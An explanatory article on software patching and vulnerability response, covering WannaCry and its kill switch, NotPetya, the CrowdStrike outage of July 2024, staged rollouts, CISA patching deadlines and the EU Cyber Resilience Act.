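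Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher who blogs as MalwareTech, was on holiday that week. His post *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) describes how he came home from lunch at about 2:30 p.m., got a copy of the worm from a friend and noticed that it looked up an unregistered domain. He immediately registered the domain, a routine step he had taken with several thousand others in the past year. A domain's owner can see where the infected machines contacting it are, and can sometimes take control of them.

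Hutchins did not yet know what this domain did. That evening he asked an employee to check the worm's code, and the employee reported that registering the domain had triggered the encryption. Another researcher had just posted the opposite. To settle it, Hutchins ran the worm on a test machine, and nothing happened. When he blocked the machine from reaching the domain and ran the worm again, it encrypted the files.

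The table shows his account alongside the timeline in *Investigation* (2018), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending auditor, on how the attack affected the NHS in England. Times are in British time.

| 12 May 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| about 9 a.m. | Infected machines start looking up the domain |
| late morning | First NHS organisations report problems |
| 1:06 p.m. | NHS England's emergency team first hears of the attack |
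| after 2:30 p.m. | Hutchins registers the domain |
| 4 p.m. | NHS England declares a major incident |
| about 6:30 p.m. | Hutchins and others work out what the domain does |
| 6:45 p.m. | NHS England takes charge of the health service's response |

The National Audit Office says a researcher activated the kill switch in the evening. By Hutchins's account, the domain was live some time before 6:23 p.m., and people understood its effect in the evening. His reaction time was therefore between five and a half and nine and a half hours, which was far too slow for Slammer and slow even for WannaCry. SecurityWeek reported that WannaCry hit more machines in its first hours than at any later time.

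It was lucky that the switch existed, but its discovery depended less on luck. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) argues that so many researchers register these domains that one of them was bound to register this one. It is uncertain why the attackers included the check, but Hutchins thinks they meant it to detect a sandbox, an isolated computer on which researchers examine malicious programs. Some sandboxes answer every web request, so an answer from an unregistered domain suggests that the program is running in one. Other malware checks several random domains for this reason. WannaCry used one fixed domain, so anyone who registered it could make every new copy behave as if it were in a sandbox.

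Registering the kill-switch domain took effect everywhere at once, and no operator had to install or approve anything. Patching was much slower, even in an emergency. By the evening of Sunday 14 May, 3,486 of England's general practices (44%) had applied the necessary patches. IT staff had worked through the weekend, when most practices were closed and restarting computers wouldn't disturb patients. Without the kill switch, the worm would have had two more days to spread among machines like these.

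### What the kill switch didn't stop

Registering the domain did not recover files that the worm had already encrypted. A decryption tool came out about a week later, but by then most victims had paid, restored their files from backups or wiped their machines, according to *Ransomware* (2022). The switch also failed on any machine that couldn't reach the internet, including sensitive computers kept offline as a precaution, which is usually sensible. If the worm reached one of these machines over an internal network, the worm got no answer from the domain and encrypted the files.

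Other attackers tried to restart WannaCry by knocking its kill-switch domain offline, but the domain stayed up. They flooded it with traffic from a variant of Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, according to *A New Methodology for Information Security Risk Assessment for Medical Devices* (2020).

New versions of the worm followed within days. On 15 May the security firm Check Point registered the domain used by one of them and saw about one connection per second (Check Point's *WannaCry* (2017)). Hutchins had warned on the first weekend that the attackers could simply remove the domain check, and someone did. The most common versions without it carried a damaged copy of the ransomware, so they spread from machine to machine but couldn't encrypt anything, and many owners never noticed them. They could still cause trouble, because a failed EternalBlue attack often crashes the target. In August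 2018 a variant of WannaCry stopped production for up to three days at plants of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, after staff connected a new machine without scanning it first.

Estimates of the outbreak's size range from the National Audit Office's "more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries" to SecurityWeek's figure of nearly half a million machines within ten days. Much of the data came from the kill-switch domain, which makes victims hard to count. The ransomware did not run on machines that contacted the domain after Hutchins registered it. Researchers testing the worm also contacted the domain, while machines without internet access never appeared in the data. As with Code Red, the number of addresses can also differ from the number of machines.

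### The National Health Service

WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England, the public bodies that run hospitals and other services, though it wasn't aimed at the NHS. (The first edition of the National Audit Office's report, in October 2017, gave 81.) The worm locked staff out of devices at 34 trusts and at 595 general practices. Another 46 trusts reported disruption without reporting an infection. Many of these had switched off their email and other systems as a precaution because they had no central advice. Others depended on records held by a neighbouring trust that was infected.

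NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments. Its data did not include repeat outpatient visits, so it estimated those from their normal ratio to first appointments, which brought the estimated total to 19,494. Neither figure includes appointments with general practitioners. At least 139 people had an urgent referral for suspected cancer cancelled. Five hospitals sent emergency patients elsewhere. Trusts reported no harm to patients, and no NHS organisation paid the ransom.

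NHS Digital had emailed trusts on 17 March and again on 28 April, telling them to install the patch. But it had no power to make them, and the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether they had. On the evening of the attack, officials set up such a check, requiring every trust to confirm by midnight that it had installed the patch or repaired the damage.

The two emails were also easy to miss because NHS Digital sent 39 such alerts between March and May 2017, about three a week.

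Officials had one other source of information, NHS Digital's security inspections. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts before the attack and 200 by February 2018, and every one had failed. Shaw told Parliament that the standard was a high bar and that some trusts had failed on patching alone. The inspections may have helped each trust find its own weaknesses, but because every trust failed, the ministry couldn't use the results to decide which trusts were in most danger and send people there first.

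The infected trusts tended to be large, with 23 of the 34 employing more staff than the median trust. Some trusts said that mergers had left them with many versions of Windows to maintain, and a worm can also reach more machines on a large network. Of the 34 trusts, 29 were in the north, the Midlands and the east of England. NHS England attributes this to those regions being hit earlier in the day, before the kill switch took effect, and not to worse security. The National Audit Office found no clear link between infection and the quality of a trust's leadership, though the inspectors who rated leadership had not assessed computer security.

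### Windows 7, Windows XP and a blocked port

Many people blamed the NHS's losses on Windows XP, a 2001 operating system that Microsoft had stopped supporting for most customers in 2014. The belief was understandable, because Microsoft issued an emergency patch for XP on the day of the attack and some hospital scanners with XP built in stopped working.

But most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and had patched in March. XP ran on about 5% of NHS devices, down from 18% in 2015, while more than 90% used Windows 7. Will Smart, the chief information officer of NHS England, told Parliament that "this was not an attack on Windows XP". The published figures don't give XP's exact share of the infections, so XP machines may still have been infected at a higher rate than others. Even so, replacing every XP machine before May 2017 would have prevented only a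 minority of the infections.

The National Audit Office found that managing internet-facing firewalls would also have guarded organisations against infection, whether or not they had installed the patch. Hospitals rarely need to share files with strangers, so they could have blocked port 445 at the edge of the network with little disruption. A firewall rule applies at once to every machine behind it, including a scanner that only its manufacturer may patch.

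The rule also had to cover N3, the private network that connected NHS sites, because WannaCry spread there too. A trust that filtered only traffic from the public internet could still catch the worm from another hospital. And if someone brought in an infected laptop, a firewall at the edge of the network wouldn't have protected the machines beside it. Trusts could have limited spread within their networks by segmenting them, but Smart said that some had not done so at all.

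Trusts had reasons for leaving machines unpatched. Smart, who had previously run IT at the Royal Free, a London hospital trust with more than 10,000 computers and devices, described weighing the risk of an attack against the risk that an update would disrupt a clinical system. That made patching a hard decision, but it's a weaker excuse for leaving port 445 open to the internet.

### NotPetya, which could also infect patched machines

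On 27 June 2017, 105 days after Microsoft's patch, a second outbreak began in Ukraine. Researchers named the malware NotPetya because it resembled older ransomware called Petya. It too displayed a ransom demand, but its creators had no working way to restore the data. Threatpost, which calls it ExPetr, describes it as a wiper disguised as ransomware. It overwrote the part of the disk that a computer reads when it starts, leaving the machine unusable.

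NotPetya first infected computers through M.E.Doc, a program that a large share of Ukrainian businesses used for accounting and tax returns. Attackers had broken into the developer's servers and added a back door to the program's updates, which they then used to deliver NotPetya to customers. The Windows patch made no difference at this stage because NotPetya arrived through a program the customers trusted.

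From the first machine in an organisation, NotPetya spread over the internal network by two routes. One was EternalBlue, along with a related exploit from the same leak, and this route worked only on machines without the March patch. The other used stolen passwords:

1. Windows keeps login details in memory so that people don't have to retype them. NotPetya searched the infected machine's memory for them.
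2. If an administrator had logged in to that machine, perhaps to repair something, it could find a login that also worked on many others.
3. It then used that login to connect to those machines with ordinary Windows administration tools and start a copy of itself on each.

The patch did not stop NotPetya from spreading through valid logins, because a fully patched machine still accepts them. A hospital that had patched 99% of its computers could lose at most the other 1% to WannaCry, but it could lose nearly all of them to NotPetya if one infected machine held a login that worked on the rest.

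In a large network, some machine is almost always unpatched. If each of $n$ machines independently has a chance $q$ of lacking the patch, the chance that at least one lacks it is

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

With $q$ at one in a thousand, this is about 10% for an office with 100 machines, 63% for a company with 1,000, and practically certain for a trust the size of the Royal Free. Threatpost cites a researcher, Erez, who warned that one vulnerable machine was enough for either WannaCry or NotPetya to succeed, even in an otherwise patched network. The warning fits NotPetya much better than WannaCry, which could infect only the vulnerable machine in such a network.

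Wu writes that organisations had to install the Microsoft patch to prevent further infections, but the patch alone was not enough. They also had to segment their networks and prevent one stolen login from opening every machine, for instance by giving each computer a different administrator password. Equifax's attackers exploited similar weaknesses that summer.

NotPetya had no kill switch that could be triggered remotely. Researchers found that it wouldn't run on a machine whose Windows folder contained a file with a particular name. Creating the file was quick and simple, but, as with a patch, somebody had to do it on every machine.

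### What NotPetya cost

The Danish shipping company Maersk, which then carried nearly a fifth of the world's container freight, was among the largest victims. It had reportedly installed M.E.Doc on a single computer in its Odesa office. The outbreak shut down Maersk's booking systems and stopped work at port terminals in several countries. The company's chairman later said that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. In August 2017 Maersk told shareholders to expect a loss of $200 million to $300 million from the attack.

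NotPetya cost FedEx about $300 million in one quarter, mostly because of damage at its Dutch subsidiary TNT Express. The drug company Merck lost about $260 million in sales in 2017 after the attack interrupted its manufacturing. These figures are more reliable than worldwide totals because companies have to answer to shareholders for them. Wu puts NotPetya's total at over $10 billion across at least 2,000 organisations, most of them in Ukraine, while *Software is infrastructure* gives about $4 billion as a conservative estimate for WannaCry. Both totals involve much guesswork, but it's plausible that NotPetya did more damage with fewer machines, because it destroyed whole corporate networks and nobody could switch it off.

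The NHS escaped NotPetya, but this is weak evidence of how well it would have resisted the worm, because an English hospital had little reason to run Ukrainian tax software or to share a network with a company that did. Smart told Parliament that the escape gave "some comfort", and Shaw credited the repairs that trusts had made after WannaCry, which may have helped.

### The agency, the vendor and the operators

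The British and American governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya. The attackers bear the main responsibility, but the argument in May 2017 was mostly about who else could have prevented WannaCry.

Two days after the outbreak, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments that collect flaws and keep them secret. In *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, he compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. He wanted an international agreement, a "Digital Geneva Convention", requiring governments to report flaws to vendors "rather than stockpile, sell, or exploit them".

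Defenders of the practice reply that intelligence agencies need some unpatched flaws to spy on hostile governments and terrorists, and that rival agencies would go on collecting them whatever the United States did. Outside government, Steve Grobman, an executive at the security firm McAfee, also saw some need for stockpiling, according to WGBH's *Microsoft president urges nuclear-like limits on cyberweapons* (2017). The NSA said in 2015 that it disclosed more than 91% of the flaws it found, but that percentage doesn't show how long it kept each flaw first. The agency could count the EternalBlue flaw as disclosed, for example, even though it kept that flaw for more than five years.

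The case for keeping the flaw secret depended on nobody else knowing about it. According to *Software is infrastructure*, the security firm Symantec later found that Chinese groups had obtained the vulnerability, and possibly parts of the NSA's toolkit, by February 2016, at least a year before the patch. From then on, the NSA's silence left American computers open to foreign attackers, whether or not the agency knew it.

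If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw at the start of 2012, XP machines would have received the patch in the normal way, because Microsoft still supported XP then. Every operator would have had five years to install it instead of 59 days, and most computers bought in the meantime would have come with it. Some machines would still have missed the patch, and criminals could have built their own exploit from it. But far fewer machines would have been vulnerable by 2017, which is the strongest point against the NSA. In the agency's favour, its warning in February 2017 allowed Microsoft to finish the patch before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. If the NSA had stayed silent, the April leak would have left every Windows user exposed with no patch to install.

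Microsoft's critics point out that it wrote the flawed code and kept shipping the old file-sharing protocol, switched on, long after it had better versions. It also kept writing patches for XP after 2014, but only for customers who paid extra. According to Central Florida Public Media's *WannaCry ransomware Microsoft calls out NSA for stockpiling vulnerabilities* (2017), it released the XP patch to everyone only on the day of the outbreak. Microsoft can answer that no company supports a product forever and that most infected NHS machines ran a system for which a free patch was available on time. The XP policy mattered most to hospitals whose scanners depended on XP, though they often couldn't have installed the patch themselves.

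Smith also held customers partly responsible, writing that they had no way to protect themselves unless they updated their systems. This overstates the case for WannaCry, because the National Audit Office found that firewalls could also have protected them. But that makes the operators more responsible, since they had two defences and many used neither. Amyas Morse, who headed the National Audit Office, said that the NHS could have prevented the attack by following basic security practice. Shaw replied that more than two-thirds of trusts had patched or had suitable firewalls, and that the rest ran large and complicated systems where changing one part could break another.

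Operators had the easiest way to prevent most of the NHS's infections, a firewall rule that they could have set in any week of that spring. The Department of Health shares the blame, because it relied on hundreds of separate organisations to act and didn't check that they had. The NSA had the best chance to reduce the damage worldwide, because it alone could have given everyone years more to patch. None of these failures excuses the others. Ending stockpiling wouldn't have eliminated the patching lag, because Code Red and Slammer infected many unpatched machines through flaws that no agency is known to have hoarded.

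### Machines still exposed to the same flaw

A month after WannaCry, the search engine Shodan found 91,081 machines on the public internet that were still vulnerable, about 4% of those offering Windows file sharing. Kopriva (2022) reported in *EternalBlue 5 years after WannaCry and NotPetya* that the count was down to 5,565 on 5 July 2022. Russia and Taiwan had over 700 each and the United States had 475. Some were probably honeypots, decoys that researchers leave open on purpose, but Kopriva thought that thousands of real machines would remain even if half were decoys.

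The fall of 94% in five years means the number of machines halved about every 15 months. If it had continued at that rate, about 500 would be left in December 2026. The true number is probably higher, because Kopriva described the improvement by 2022 as slow, and the remaining machines tend to be ones nobody looks after. The decline also includes machines that people scrapped or put behind a firewall without patching them. Nobody can count those behind firewalls from outside, but an infected computer in the same building could still reach them.

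More recent figures cover attacks rather than vulnerable machines. Kaspersky's security products protected 71,860 users from ransomware in the second quarter of 2026, and for 7.14% of them, or about 5,100, the ransomware was WannaCry (Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Non-mobile statistics*). It was the most common ransomware family that Kaspersky identified by name. The figure doesn't show that 5,100 computers lacked the patch, because it counts blocked attacks, and a leftover copy of the file on an old disk can set off the same alarm. In the first half of 2026, TXOne Networks, which sells security products for factories, was still detecting attacks on another file-sharing flaw that Microsoft had fixed in the same March 2017 bulletin.

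## Automatic updates, deadlines and the cost of a bad update

Automatic updating can protect even machines that nobody looks after, because it doesn't need anyone to act. For the same reason, a faulty update can reach millions of machines before any of their operators have tested it.

### How a program updates itself

An automatic update usually goes through six steps:

1. The program, or a helper running in the background, regularly asks the vendor's server whether a newer version exists.
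2. If there is one, it downloads the new files.
3. It checks their digital signature. The vendor signs each update with a private key, and the program rejects any file whose signature doesn't match.
4. It installs the new files, often beside the old ones so that people can keep working.
5. The new code takes effect when the program or the machine restarts.
6. If the new version fails to start, a well-designed updater goes back to the old one.

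With automatic updates, the operator no longer has to hear about the patch, judge its urgency, find a time for it or install it, and often only has to restart the machine. The vendor has to do the testing, because an operator whose machines install an update within hours has no time to try it elsewhere first. A digital signature on the update doesn't help if attackers take over the vendor's release process, and NotPetya arrived through a vendor's own update servers.

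In *Why Silent Updates Boost Security*, Duebendorfer and Frei (2009) compared four browsers that automated these steps to different degrees. A browser reports its version to every website it visits, so they could count versions in Google's server logs. The table gives each browser's best result among its recent releases, as a share of that day's users of the same major version.

| Browser | How an update reached the user | On the new version after 21 days |
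|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Checked every five hours and installed in the background | 97% |
| Firefox | Downloaded the update, then asked for one click | 85% |
| Safari | Came through Apple's system updates, which the user had to approve | 53% |
| Opera | Checked weekly, then led the user through about ten decisions | 24% |

Firefox was ahead of Chrome for the first five days, probably because it asked people to restart. Chrome replaced its files silently and waited for the next restart, but some people kept the browser open for weeks. Duebendorfer and Frei suggested adding a gentle reminder to restart. Users who wrote to them after an earlier study had explained why they avoided updates. Some updates had interrupted their work, and one kind of prompt could appear during a public presentation. Other updates had broken something or changed a familiar screen, with no sure way to go back.

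The comparison can't isolate the effect of automation, because people chose their browsers. Chrome was less than a year old, and its early users may have been keener on new software than most. Duebendorfer also worked at Google, which makes Chrome. But Nappa and colleagues also found that updates reached half of installed copies sooner for Chrome than for Firefox. Even a small obstacle can slow updates considerably. When Apple began to require a recent version of its operating system for Safari updates, the share of Safari users who had the new browser version after three weeks fell from 53% to 33%.

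Organisations still leave much of this work to people. Murphy and Stone describe slow firms as failing to automate key processes, so urgent work has to wait for a person. According to *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026), Verizon's 2026 breach report found that organisations had fully fixed 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% in 2024. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, and the share of these flaws left entirely untouched rose from 12% to 16%. Verizon seems to count a flaw as fully fixed only when an organisation has fixed it on every machine, which would explain why these results look so much worse than the 9% of individual instances that stay open long term.

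These figures don't separate machines that update themselves from the rest. Qualys' *How to Meet a 3-Day Remediation SLA* (2026) reports that most instances of high-risk flaws are on ordinary, non-critical computers that suit automatic patching, though Qualys sells a tool for this. If Qualys is right, automation could clear most of the backlog and leave staff more time for servers. But an attacker may need only one unpatched server to get in, as happened at Equifax.

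### Waiting for other people to find the faults

An operator who chooses when to install a patch can wait and see whether it breaks other people's machines. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, asked how long this is worth doing. The risk that a patch will turn out to be faulty falls as more people use it without trouble, while the risk of attack rises. They advise installing the patch on the first day $t$ when

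$$p_{\text{fail}}(t)\,e_{\text{recover}} + e_{\text{patch}} \le p_{\text{breach}}(t)\,e_{\text{breach}}$$

On the left, $p_{\text{fail}}$ is the chance that the patch causes a failure, $e_{\text{recover}}$ is the cost of recovering from one, and $e_{\text{patch}}$ is the cost of installing the patch. On the right, $p_{\text{breach}}$ is the chance of a break-in without the patch, and $e_{\text{breach}}$ is its cost. If installation costs almost nothing and a break-in costs $C$ times as much as recovering from a bad patch, the rule becomes $p_{\text{fail}}(t) \le C\,p_{\text{breach}}(t)$.

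To estimate the risk of a faulty patch, Beattie and colleagues looked up 136 CVE entries from 1999 to 2001. Of the 112 entries that had a patch to assess, 20 (18%) had one that the vendor later revised or withdrew. Half of the faults came to light within 17.5 days of release, but one took 500 days. The number of newly discovered faults dropped off after about 10 days and again after about 30, so they recommended patching at one of those two points.

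Twenty faulty patches are a small sample for such exact advice, and the study doesn't measure how much harm they did. Some of the dates are also debatable. One Microsoft patch counts as faulty for six months, though it was harmless for the first four, until it conflicted with a later service pack. According to a footnote in the paper, waiting would also work much less well if everyone did it, because nobody would find the faults.

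The rule itself is also flawed. Total risk is smallest on the day when waiting one more day would add as much risk of attack as it would remove risk of a bad patch. Beattie and colleagues place the minimum where the two curves cross, which is not generally the same day.

The difference matters when exploits appear quickly. Suppose that 18% of patches are faulty, that half of the remaining faults are discovered every 17.5 days, and that a break-in costs ten times as much as a bad patch. Once an exploit exists, attackers break into an unpatched machine on average once every 1,000 days. The table shows the expected cost of each choice, where 1 is the cost of one bad patch.

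| Exploit appears on | Patch on day 0 | Patch on day 10 | Patch on day 30 | Best day, and its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.05 | Day 30, 0.05 |
| Day 10 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.25 | Day 10, 0.12 |
| Day 1 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.34 | Day 1, 0.17 |

If the exploit takes a month to appear, waiting 30 days to patch is excellent advice. If it takes a day, waiting that long leads to about twice the loss of patching immediately. In that case, the crossing rule would put patching on day 12, with a loss of 0.22. If attackers were using the flaw before the patch came out, the best day to patch is day 0.

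Most flaws are never exploited in real attacks. At the 1.4% exploitation rate VulnCheck reported, the expected harm from waiting is so low that the best delay for a flaw picked at random is about 100 days, assuming 18% of patches are faulty. If only 1% are faulty, the best delay is about 26 days. On either assumption, an operator should patch immediately once attackers are using the flaw, so news of exploitation is far more useful than a fixed waiting period for deciding when to patch.

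*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) modelled the race between patching and exploitation. With the delays measured in earlier studies, the share of systems an attacker could exploit peaked at 41% on day 55 and was still 8.5% after a year. Immediate exploits made this markedly worse, but writing patches faster helped little because most of the delay came from installation.

The model leaves out how a bad patch affects the next decision. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025), a review of research on patching, argues that a team's past experience strongly influences whether it installs later patches. Adam Shostack, one of Beattie's co-authors, wrote on a security mailing list that administrators remember the bad patches and forget the ones that worked (Shostack). Administrators may therefore wait longer to install patches than the true failure rate justifies.

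### The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that detects attacks on companies' computers. Its sensor runs inside the core of Windows and starts early so it can catch malicious programs that also start early. A failure in the core stops the whole machine, whereas other programs usually keep running when an ordinary program fails.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating the sensor. New versions of its code went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The sensor also used files of rules describing suspicious behaviour, which CrowdStrike did not regard as code. CrowdStrike sent these files to all customers without stages, to detect new attack techniques quickly.

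CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a sensor version released in February 2024, which introduced a new type of rule with 21 input fields but supplied only 20 values. In every test, and in the first four rules CrowdStrike released, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which accepts anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. Those rules worked for four months.

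At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. The program that checks rules before release was written to expect 21 values from the sensor, and it approved both. When a sensor applied the rule that used the 21st field, it read past the end of its list of 20 values, outside the memory it was allowed to access, and Windows crashed.

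CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. That is more than 100 times as many as Slammer infected. Many belonged to companies that run essential services. TechTarget reported that the outage halted airline services and disrupted hospitals and government agencies, with effects lasting into the following week.

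CrowdStrike had spread the faulty file over the internet in little more than an hour, and withdrawing it protected only machines that hadn't yet received it. Machines that already had the file would load it at each start and typically crash before they could download the correction. Customers had to start each machine in Windows's safe mode, which loads only the essentials, and delete the file (GeekWire). If the disk was encrypted, they might also need a recovery key.

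By 29 July, the number of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been the week before the update. That percentage includes machines that never crashed, so it doesn't show how many of the 8.5 million crashed machines were still waiting for repair.

CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs, made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it, and added tests that put a specific value in every field. It also began to release rules in stages and let customers decide when to receive them. The length check would have prevented this crash, and releasing rules in stages can limit the damage from a fault that nobody has thought to test for.

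### How large a first stage, and for how long

In a staged rollout, the vendor releases an update to a small share of machines first and widens the release only if nothing breaks. Suppose 8.5 million machines are online, each installs the update as soon as its stage opens, and the update crashes every machine that installs it. The damage depends on how many machines the rollout has reached when the vendor notices the crashes and stops it.

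| Stages | Crashed if the vendor stops after 15 minutes | Crashed if it stops after 78 minutes | Average delay for a good update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 8.5 million | 8.5 million | None |
| 1%, then 10% after 30 minutes, then everyone after an hour | 85,000 | 8.5 million | 57 minutes |
| 1%, then everyone after 2 hours | 85,000 | 85,000 | 2 hours |
| 0.1%, then 1% after 2 hours, then everyone after 4 hours | 8,500 | 8,500 | 4 hours |

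The three-stage rollout in the second row would have crashed every machine if the vendor had taken as long as CrowdStrike did to stop the update, because the last stage would already have started. Each stage has to last longer than the vendor takes to notice a problem. Fewer customers complain when fewer machines crash, so the vendor also needs an automatic alarm for machines that install an update and then stop responding.

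Releasing an update in stages delays protection for everyone outside the first group. If attackers break into unprotected machines at the earlier rate of one per 1,000 machine-days, a two-hour delay for 99% of 8.5 million machines allows about 700 break-ins. If the update is faulty, the same delay saves about 8.4 million machines from crashing. If a crash and a break-in do equal harm, the delay prevents more harm than it causes when more than one update in 12,000 is this bad, or one every 33 years for a vendor that sends an update every day. If a break-in does ten times as much harm as a crash, the threshold is one update in 1,200, or about one every three years.

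Most updates don't stop an attack that is already hitting customers at this rate, so the calculation probably overstates the harm from waiting. A 24-hour first stage is harder to justify because it allows about 8,400 break-ins. If each does ten times as much harm as a crash, the stage is worthwhile only if more than one update in 100 is disastrous. Detecting crashes sooner makes more sense than lengthening the stage.

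Some faults would get through any of these schedules. A patch might corrupt files so slowly that nobody notices for months, and half of the faults in Beattie and colleagues' sample took more than 17.5 days to discover. A fault that affects only one unusual kind of machine will also go unnoticed if the first stage doesn't include that kind.

### Deadlines for American agencies

From late 2021 CISA required civilian federal agencies to fix each flaw on its list of known exploited vulnerabilities by a set date. CISA's *BOD 22-01* normally allowed two weeks, or six months if the flaw's CVE number dated from before 2021. CISA granted no exceptions, and an agency that couldn't install a patch in time had to take the machine off its network. But SecurityWeek reported that agencies faced no penalty for missing a deadline. CISA would remove a flaw from the list only if the vendor's patch did more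 harm than the flaw, and would restore the flaw to the list once the vendor fixed the patch.

Operators fix flaws listed in CISA's KEV catalog faster than others, though it's unclear how much of this is due to the list. According to The Record, Bitsight found that listed flaws took a median of 174 days to fix, 3.5 times faster than others, which would put the others at about 600 days. Bitsight's data include many organisations outside government, which CISA can't command. Attackers' interest and press coverage could also explain part of the gap. Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?* reports that listed flaws of critical severity were fixed 2.6 times faster than unlisted ones, but that there was almost no difference for medium severity. If the listing itself prompted people to act, listed medium-severity flaws should have been fixed faster too.

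Moody's later figures, also from Bitsight, show a much smaller gap, 87 days against 107, though they leave out the slowest repairs. A CISA official told Congress that CISA had directed federal agencies to fix more than 12 million instances of listed flaws in two years (The Record). Without a comparison, we can't tell from that total how many the agencies would have fixed anyway.

In June 2026 CISA replaced these deadlines with new ones, partly because it expects AI to shorten the time between a patch and its exploitation. The deadline now depends on whether the flaw is on the list, whether outsiders can reach the machine, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether it gives them total or only partial control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all sixteen combinations:

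| Outsiders can reach the machine | Attack can run automatically | Control gained | Deadline if listed | Deadline if not listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, and check for a break-in | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days, and check for a break-in | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days, and check for a break-in | 60 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
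| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 14 days | Next major upgrade |

The Struts flaw at Equifax belongs in the top row. A deadline three days after its disclosure would have fallen on 10 March 2017, the day of the first intrusion. CISA also requires agencies to keep a record of every machine that outsiders can reach, and Equifax had no such record.

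An agency can lengthen its deadline by reducing the danger. For example, taking a machine off the internet extends the deadline for an unlisted flaw in the top row from 3 days to 60. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, also describes CISA's advice for the most urgent cases. Within two hours of a new listing, staff should determine whether they have to check for a break-in. They should then collect the evidence in a machine's memory before installing the patch, because switching off the machine erases that evidence.

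CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency CISA analysed, 1% of flaws fell under the three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Deferring that 60% shortens the queue because the upgrade can fix many old flaws at once, whereas ranking alone only reorders it. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the list at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Verizon's data lend his doubt some support. Sistany reports that 60 to 70% of listed flaws were still open after seven days, however mature the organisation's security was.

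Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the deadlines, so no results exist yet. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for providers to adopt matching rules.

### What the EU requires of manufacturers

Unlike CISA's directive, which binds some operators, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act binds companies that make or sell digital products in Europe. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. This duty also covers products already on the market.

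The Act's duties to fix flaws and supply updates begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to provide security updates throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Where automatic security updates suit the product, they must be on by default. Users must have an easy way to switch them off or postpone them, and the Act doesn't oblige anyone to install a patch.

Sistany's main objection is that a manufacturer has to report a flaw only once someone exploits it. The manufacturer can find a flaw in its own product, rate it as serious and ship the product anyway without having to report it. Customers can't tell a product with hundreds of known, unfixed flaws from one with none, so they can't pay more for the better one. Sistany proposes measuring the share of known flaws that a manufacturer fixes before release. The manufacturer would also have to state how it searched, since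 it could otherwise improve its score by searching less.

Reporting every unfixed flaw to a regulator would be risky. Sistany argues that a company's list of confirmed, unfixed flaws is more useful to an attacker than its source code. A government database holding many companies' lists would be an even better target. Publishing only the share would avoid most of this danger.

### Protection without a patch

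An operator can often protect a machine when a patch isn't ready or can't be installed. A firewall can block the traffic an exploit needs, as firewalls did against WannaCry by blocking port 445. The operator can also isolate the machine from all but the few systems it has to work with, or switch off the vulnerable feature. For the OpenSSL flaw of 2002, switching it off meant changing one line. Beattie and colleagues thought that an operator who can do without a service while a patch is pending probably shouldn't be running it at all.

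Factories and power stations rely on such measures because patching them takes long planning, downtime and testing. *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (2025) describes a minimum routine for them: watch CISA's list, look up the vendor's advice for each flaw, and turn documented workarounds into a plan that staff can follow.

In November 2026, Symantec analyst Dick O'Brien argued that everyone should shift effort from patching to mitigation because organisations "can't patch their way out of AI" (Coker, 2026, *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*). He advised them to assume that an exploit will succeed, and to measure how quickly they limit the damage instead of how quickly they patch. The recommended measures include blocking suspicious behaviour, letting only approved programs run, giving each account and AI agent as few rights as possible, and inspecting data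 before it leaves a machine.

Symantec sells security software of this kind, so it gains if customers take the advice. But O'Brien's examples show a limit to patching. Amazon detected an attempt to exploit a flaw called PHP2Shell four days before the flaw was disclosed in October 2026, and more attempts began 19 minutes after the disclosure. No operator could have patched in time for the first attempt, but a restriction already in place might have stopped it. In a September attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, AI agents continued the attack on their own after the break-in. Defenders detected them within 19 minutes, but took another 19 hours to begin responding and nine more to contain the attack. Faster patching would not have shortened the 28 hours between detection and containment.

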